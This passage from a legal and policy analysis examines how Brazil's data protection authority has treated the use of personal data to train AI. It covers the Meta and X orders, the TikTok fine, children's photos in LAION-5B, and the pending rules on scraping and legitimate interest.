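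The plan also left past training unresolved, and an opt-out form does little for someone whose posts have already influenced a finished model. Idec quoted help pages in which Meta described, in the present tense, using posts, photos and captions to train its models, and warned that the harm might already be irreversible. The Future of Privacy Forum found it unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilian users' data before the July order, and what would happen to those data if it had.

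In its August decision, the ANPD's board decided only that the risk no longer justified an emergency halt. It expressly left to the continuing inspection whether legitimate interest is a valid basis for training AI and whether Meta's safeguards deal adequately with sensitive data. A company that copies Meta's notices and opt-out therefore knows roughly how to avoid a suspension, but has no ruling that its training is lawful.

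### The order against X

The ANPD had been investigating X, formerly Twitter, since July 2024 over the use of posts to train Grok, the chatbot available on the platform. X then announced a new privacy policy, effective 15 November, under which it would share users' data and posts for AI training. The ANPD told Agência Brasil (2024) that it might take further measures if it identified a risk of significant harm.

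The ANPD gave X five days to stop using the data of under-18s to train generative AI, in a decision that Digital Policy Alert dates to 13 December. According to the ANPD's official statement, carried by MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024), X also had to state the restriction in its privacy policy or help centre, disable the data-sharing options for minors and clarify whether its privacy impact assessments applied to Brazil.

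The decision also benefited adults. The consultancy Brownpipe, which identifies it as Decision Dispatch 29/2024, reports that the ANPD objected to terms of use allowing X to use content "for any purpose". X had to define its purposes and explain the effects on people's privacy. It also had to exclude data from private accounts. Both requirements follow easily from the guide, because an unlimited purpose is not specific, and people who restrict their posts to approved followers strongly expect the company not to use those posts for something else.

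The ANPD was slower and milder with X than with Meta. It stopped all of Meta's training on personal data six days after Meta's policy took effect, then allowed training on adults' data to resume once Meta had a plan. It acted against X four weeks after X's policy took effect, and banned training only on minors' data. This may be partly because X already had a data-sharing setting it could switch off, whereas Meta had hidden its form behind a series of menus. The ANPD had also just negotiated an outcome with Meta that it could use as a model. By the end of 2024, both companies could train on adults' public posts, subject to conditions, but not on minors' data.

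The ban on using minors' data works only if the company can identify which data are minors'. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 will be treated as an adult unless the company checks the user's age. A photograph of a toddler on a parent's account is harder to identify as a minor's data, because the account holder is an adult. Lima and Augustini raise this problem of "sharenting", parents' habit of posting about their children. The August decision did not specify how Meta would keep such pictures out of training.

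### The investigations in late 2026 and the TikTok fine

The ANPD does not appear to have published a final decision against either company by early December 2026. The agency's monitoring report for July 2023 to June 2025, *3º Relatório de Ciclo de Monitoramento* (Mendes, Mendonça et al., 2025), lists 35 new inspections and three new sanctioning proceedings, the separate procedure through which the ANPD imposes fines. The inspections include a case number that differs from Meta's by one digit. This does not quite prove that Meta faced no sanctioning proceeding, because such a proceeding gets a new number and the list does not name companies.

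In 2026 the ANPD examined Grok in a separate case about sexual deepfakes. In its technical note, the agency treats the large-scale use of personal data in training as a risk in itself, alongside the system's ability to imitate a real person's face or voice. But the case concerns what Grok produces, and the legal basis for training it falls under the earlier investigation.

An August 2026 decision against TikTok shows how a case can end, although it did not concern AI training. The ANPD (2026) fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, R$153.7 million for five violations involving children's and adolescents' data. The fine equals more than eight years of the daily penalty the ANPD had threatened to impose on Meta. The ANPD also ordered ByteDance to delete the data it had collected unlawfully, and the company committed to a compliance plan. ByteDance had ten working days to appeal to the board.

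TikTok had relied on contract (Art. 7, V) as its legal basis. In *Relatório de Instrução (PUB) Nº 2/2026/CGS/SFI* (2026), the ANPD's staff concluded that this basis could cover neither the feed that children and adolescents could watch without an account nor the registration of adolescents. Under Brazilian civil law, minors generally need a parent or guardian to represent or assist them to make a contract, and TikTok lacked adequate mechanisms to ensure this. The staff described processing without any valid basis in Art. 7 as an especially serious infringement because the requirement for a legal basis is fundamental to the LGPD.

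The decision makes contract an unpromising basis for training AI on minors' data unless a parent is involved, but it does not affect the use of legitimate interest. It also suggests that the ANPD will not accept a user's own statement of age as sufficient, since its staff faulted TikTok for failing to improve age checks after an explicit warning.

The two cases also moved at different speeds. The ANPD halted Meta's training within a week but imposed no fine, and its August 2024 decision did not settle what should happen to data Meta had already used. The TikTok case began with a complaint in March 2021 and led to a fine almost five and a half years later. At that pace, an inspection opened in July 2024 would end in late 2029.

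## Web scraping and generative AI: the debate and the pending rules, 2023 to 2026

Meta and X wanted to train on posts by their own users, whom they could email and who had at least stated an age when they signed up. A developer that scrapes the web has usually never dealt with the people whose data it copies. It gets the data indirectly and uses it for something unrelated to why it was posted. The developer therefore has a much weaker case than a social network under the factors the ANPD's 2024 guide lists for judging legitimate expectation.

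The measures that persuaded the ANPD to let Meta resume training are also hard for a scraper to copy. A scraper can post a notice on its own website, but the people whose data it collects have no reason to visit that site. It also cannot simply exclude minors' accounts, because web pages rarely show the author's age.

Costa and colleagues describe scraping programs that can collect one kind of material, such as opinions, or copy billions of pages and return at regular intervals for more. Many developers also use copies made by others. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly copies large parts of the web and gives the results away, and developers combine them with books, articles and their own scraped data. Deleting a post from a website does not remove it from these copies, and every developer who downloads a copy needs its own legal basis.

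### Brazilian children in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.85 billion links to captioned images that developers have used to train image generators. The German non-profit LAION built it from Common Crawl's data. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that the dataset included 170 photographs of Brazilian children from at least ten states.

Its researchers had examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. The true number is therefore probably much higher, but this sample can be used to estimate it only if the researchers chose the entries at random. Some captions or web addresses contained the child's name. One photograph showed a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the accompanying information revealed both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. Relatives had posted some of the pictures on personal blogs years before LAION-5B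 existed.

A developer who relied on legitimate interest to use that photograph would have to show that the sisters' best interest prevailed, but its use has no obvious benefit for them. LAION could not use the research basis either, because it is not a Brazilian organisation.

LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photographs off the internet, and that this was the best protection. Deleting a photograph prevents further downloads, because LAION-5B contains links to images, but it doesn't affect copies that developers have already downloaded or models they have already trained. Families would also need to know about the dataset.

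### Complaints about data aggregators

The ANPD was concerned about scraping before the LAION-5B findings. In a technical note on enforcement priorities for 2024 and 2025, the ANPD (2023) listed scraping and data aggregators as one of four themes, alongside AI, children's data and data subjects' rights. Aggregators are companies that gather scattered information about people into one database, often by scraping.

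Mendes and colleagues counted 545 admissible complaints and petitions about aggregators from July 2023 to June 2025. Only banks and other financial companies (746) and the services sector (684) had more. JusBrasil, a website that makes court records searchable, was the subject of 71 individual petitions, more than any other company.

These figures are a poor guide to scraping for AI. People notice an aggregator when their names come up in a search, but they have no similar way to notice a photograph in a training set. That is probably why researchers, rather than parents, found the children in LAION-5B. Aggregators also want to identify people, while developers of general-purpose models usually do not care who wrote a sentence. This difference helps AI developers because it may reduce the harm, but they still need a legal basis when they copy the page.

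### The ANPD's study of generative AI

The study by Costa and colleagues began in 2023 as an internal resource for ANPD staff and was published in Portuguese in November 2024 and in English in July 2026. They call it preliminary and warn that parts may be out of date. It is not formal guidance, so a company cannot rely on it as it can on the 2024 guide.

Besides requiring scrapers to have a legal basis and to exclude unnecessary personal data, the study recommends that developers document in detail where their data came from and how they combined and filtered them. This would be especially useful for scraped data, because the people whose data were collected can rarely check these details themselves.

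Costa and colleagues are less clear about what remains in a trained model. They deny that the model stores specific information, but write that sharing it tends to involve the data "mathematically embedded" in it. Perhaps they mean that a model keeps patterns rather than records, and that some of those patterns can still lead back to a person. The difference matters to anyone who uses someone else's model, because Costa and colleagues want everyone in the supply chain to remain accountable until the personal data are definitively deleted. On that view, a shop that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own customers' chats might also have to answer for personal data that the original developer scraped.

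### The consultation of November 2024

The ANPD opened a public consultation on AI on 6 November 2024 and, after an extension, closed it on 24 January 2025. Two of its 15 questions were about whether consent and legitimate interest could support the processing of personal data in AI systems. The question on legitimate interest mentioned scraping for training and the rule against using this basis for sensitive data.

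In its summary, Technical Note 12/2025, the ANPD (2025) counted 124 participants. Half were individuals, 25% were companies, 22% were non-profit organisations and 3% were public institutions. Only three of the individuals described themselves as teachers or professors, although 23 gave no profession. Seventy participants answered on behalf of an organisation that processes personal data.

The ANPD's staff grouped the answers on legal bases by argument without naming who had made them. The summary therefore describes the disagreement well, but does not show which positions industry, civil society and academics took. Its references to a "majority" also need some caution, since more than half of the participants spoke for organisations with a direct interest in the answer.

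### Legitimate interest for scraped data

Most participants thought that legitimate interest could be a valid legal basis for training, provided the developer carried out a balancing test. Their best argument was that a developer cannot ask millions of strangers for consent, and that a dataset limited to people who agreed might be incomplete or unrepresentative. Honouring withdrawals of consent would also mean tracing particular people through unstructured text, which carries its own privacy risks.

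Supporters would allow scraping if the data were publicly accessible, the effect on people was minimal and those people had no expectation of privacy. The last condition is weaker than the ANPD's own test. A man who describes his divorce on an open forum expects strangers to read it, but he may not expect a company to train a chatbot on it. Supporters have a better argument in Art. 7, § 7, which allows public data to be used for new purposes on certain conditions.

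Opponents replied that scraping prevents people from consenting, checking whether the use is appropriate or controlling which data a company takes. Some thought companies that collected data indiscriminately from the internet were failing the balancing test. One participant suggested that if AI cannot comply with data protection law, the problem may be the technology rather than the law. Others would limit legitimate interest to processing that serves society and has no alternative, a stricter test than that of the LGPD, which accepts a company's own commercial interests.

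The objection to indiscriminate collection is much stronger, because the LGPD limits processing to what is strictly necessary. Some participants argued that large-scale training is incompatible with this necessity principle, while others said that the principle limits irrelevant data, not volume. One participant added that the possibility of training a model someday does not justify keeping personal data, and that training cannot legitimise data a company has kept unlawfully.

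A developer can meet part of this objection by choosing its sources. If it wants a model that writes formal Portuguese, for example, it could scrape official gazettes and newspapers and leave out personal blogs. The gazettes and newspapers still contain personal data, but the developer can explain why it needs them, which would be much harder to do for every page it can reach.

Participants also disagreed about how specific the purpose of a general-purpose model must be. One proposed describing the type of system and its technically feasible functions. Another suggested a general purpose for the model and a narrower one for each use. The second approach would help people understand what happens after training, but it would not let them judge uses that nobody had thought of when the developer scraped their data.

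### Opting out of scraped datasets

The most detailed opt-out proposal included a minimum notice period before training and a right to object without giving reasons. People could also object to the use of a particular source, for example by listing the address of their travel blog.

Other participants stressed technical limits, and some considered deleting data from a trained model unfeasible or too expensive. One view was that an objection should affect only future versions of a system, and should have no effect if the company showed that its interests still prevailed. Participants also suggested blocking a person's verified data from the model's answers and excluding that data from later training runs.

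The blog proposal is attractive because a developer can exclude a web address from scraping without learning anything about the author. Requests by name are harder to carry out, because a developer who receives one from a Maria da Silva needs more information to distinguish her from others with that name. Listing her blog also would not prevent the scraping of a photograph of her on her cousin's page.

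Applying objections only to future versions of a model is realistic because retraining is expensive, but it rewards companies for training first and telling people later. A notice period before training would remove that advantage if people saw the notice, but most people whose data is scraped probably would not. An opt-out can therefore strengthen a scraper's case under the balancing test, but it is a weaker safeguard than it was for Meta, because Meta could tell its users about the opt-out form directly.

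### Whether filtering can deal with sensitive data

Participants largely agreed that legitimate interest cannot support the deliberate processing of sensitive data. They disagreed about sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident. Some argued that even accidental processing rules out legitimate interest. Others would accept legitimate interest if the developer took suitable precautions, and cited guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators.

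The case for tolerating some sensitive data in training sets is mainly practical. Ordinary text often mentions details such as a politician's party membership or a footballer's injury. If one such detail made a whole dataset unlawful, hardly anyone could train a large language model on the basis of legitimate interest. Some participants also warned that removing all sensitive data could worsen a model's performance and make bias harder to correct.

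Art. 11 better supports the stricter side, because it contains no exception for accidental processing. Some participants argued that data are sensitive only if the developer aims to identify a trait such as religion and link it to a person. That is hard to reconcile with § 1, which extends the article to processing that reveals sensitive data and may cause harm, whatever the developer's aim. The ANPD has not settled the question, since it let Meta resume training without ruling on it.

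Participants proposed precautions at different stages, and these are not equally useful:

| Precaution | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid sources likely to contain sensitive data | The developer never collects most of it | Stray details on ordinary pages |
| Remove sensitive data before training | The model does not learn from what the filter catches | The developer has already collected and scanned the data |
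| Label sensitive data and stop the model from repeating them | People are less likely to see the data in an answer | The developer has trained on the data |

Blocking a model's answers may reduce harm, but it cannot provide a legal basis for the earlier training. A developer would do best to choose its sources carefully first, then filter personal data out of what remains. Even then, it would be relying on the ANPD to tolerate the small amount of personal data left.

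Children's data raise a similar problem. Participants strongly agreed that a child's best interest must guide the processing, and at least one thought scrapers should not collect children's data at all. But a developer has to recognise the data to exclude them. Software that estimates age from a face has to analyse the face, so it may create the biometric data the developer was trying to avoid. Excluding family blogs and school websites is less precise but less intrusive.

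### What is still pending

The ANPD's AI project, which covers legal bases for training, began in May 2024. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) reports that the agency's staff were still drafting the text on 30 June 2026. A separate project on data aggregators, opened on 30 December 2025, is supposed to clarify their legal bases and the limits on using public data. It had only reached an early stage of impact analysis.

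The ANPD's draft *Agenda Regulatória* for 2027 and 2028 includes an item on generative AI. Under this item, the ANPD would set conditions for relying on legitimate interest to train models and safeguards for using sensitive data. The table lists this item and related projects.

| Project | Stage on 30 June 2026 | Target in the draft agenda |
|---|---|---|
| AI, including legal bases for training | Staff drafting the text | For generative AI: impact analysis in late 2027, consultation in early 2028, approval in late 2028 |
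| Data aggregators | Early impact analysis | No separate item |
| Data subjects' rights | Board to decide on a public consultation | Approval in early 2027 |
| Impact reports | Impact analysis nearly finished | Consultation in early 2027, approval in late 2027 |
| Anonymisation guide | Draft before the board | No item |

The draft agenda would send generative AI back to impact analysis more than a year after staff began drafting a text. The ANPD could still publish something from the current project first. If it does not, developers will wait until late 2028 for rules on a question the agency left open in the Meta case in August 2024.

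Scraping could also be left out of both ANPD's enforcement priorities and its plans for specific regulation. In a technical note, ANPD (2025) staff dropped aggregators from the proposed enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027. They expected existing cases to guide the sector until the agency issued a specific regulation, but the draft agenda has no separate item for one and mentions aggregators' scraping only under credit protection.

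Machado and Vieira report that the ANPD removed its separate project on children's data from the 2025–2026 agenda because rules under the ECA Digital, the law on children's online safety, could cover the subject. The draft agenda has an item on children's use of generative AI, but it concerns the chatbots they talk to. The item on training is broad enough to include children's data but does not mention children. No item in the draft expressly addresses photographs of children like those in LAION-5B.

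Enforcement may bring answers sooner. The ANPD's staff proposed 20 enforcement activities on emerging technologies, particularly generative AI, with half due by mid-2027 and the rest by the end of that year. There may be fewer than 20 investigations, because the ANPD also counts important steps in existing cases and the adoption of common interpretations as activities.

Congress could change the law itself. The Senate has approved an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, but the Chamber of Deputies has delayed its vote. In June 2026 the Chamber's president postponed the vote while seeking an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a delay until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with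 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

Some participants in the ANPD's consultation urged the agency to wait for the bill before adding safeguards for sensitive or children's data. Waiting looked more reasonable in January 2025, a few weeks after the Senate vote, than it does now. The ANPD can explain how legitimate interest applies to training without the bill, but only Congress can add a new legal basis for sensitive data, because a regulation cannot extend the list in Art. 11.
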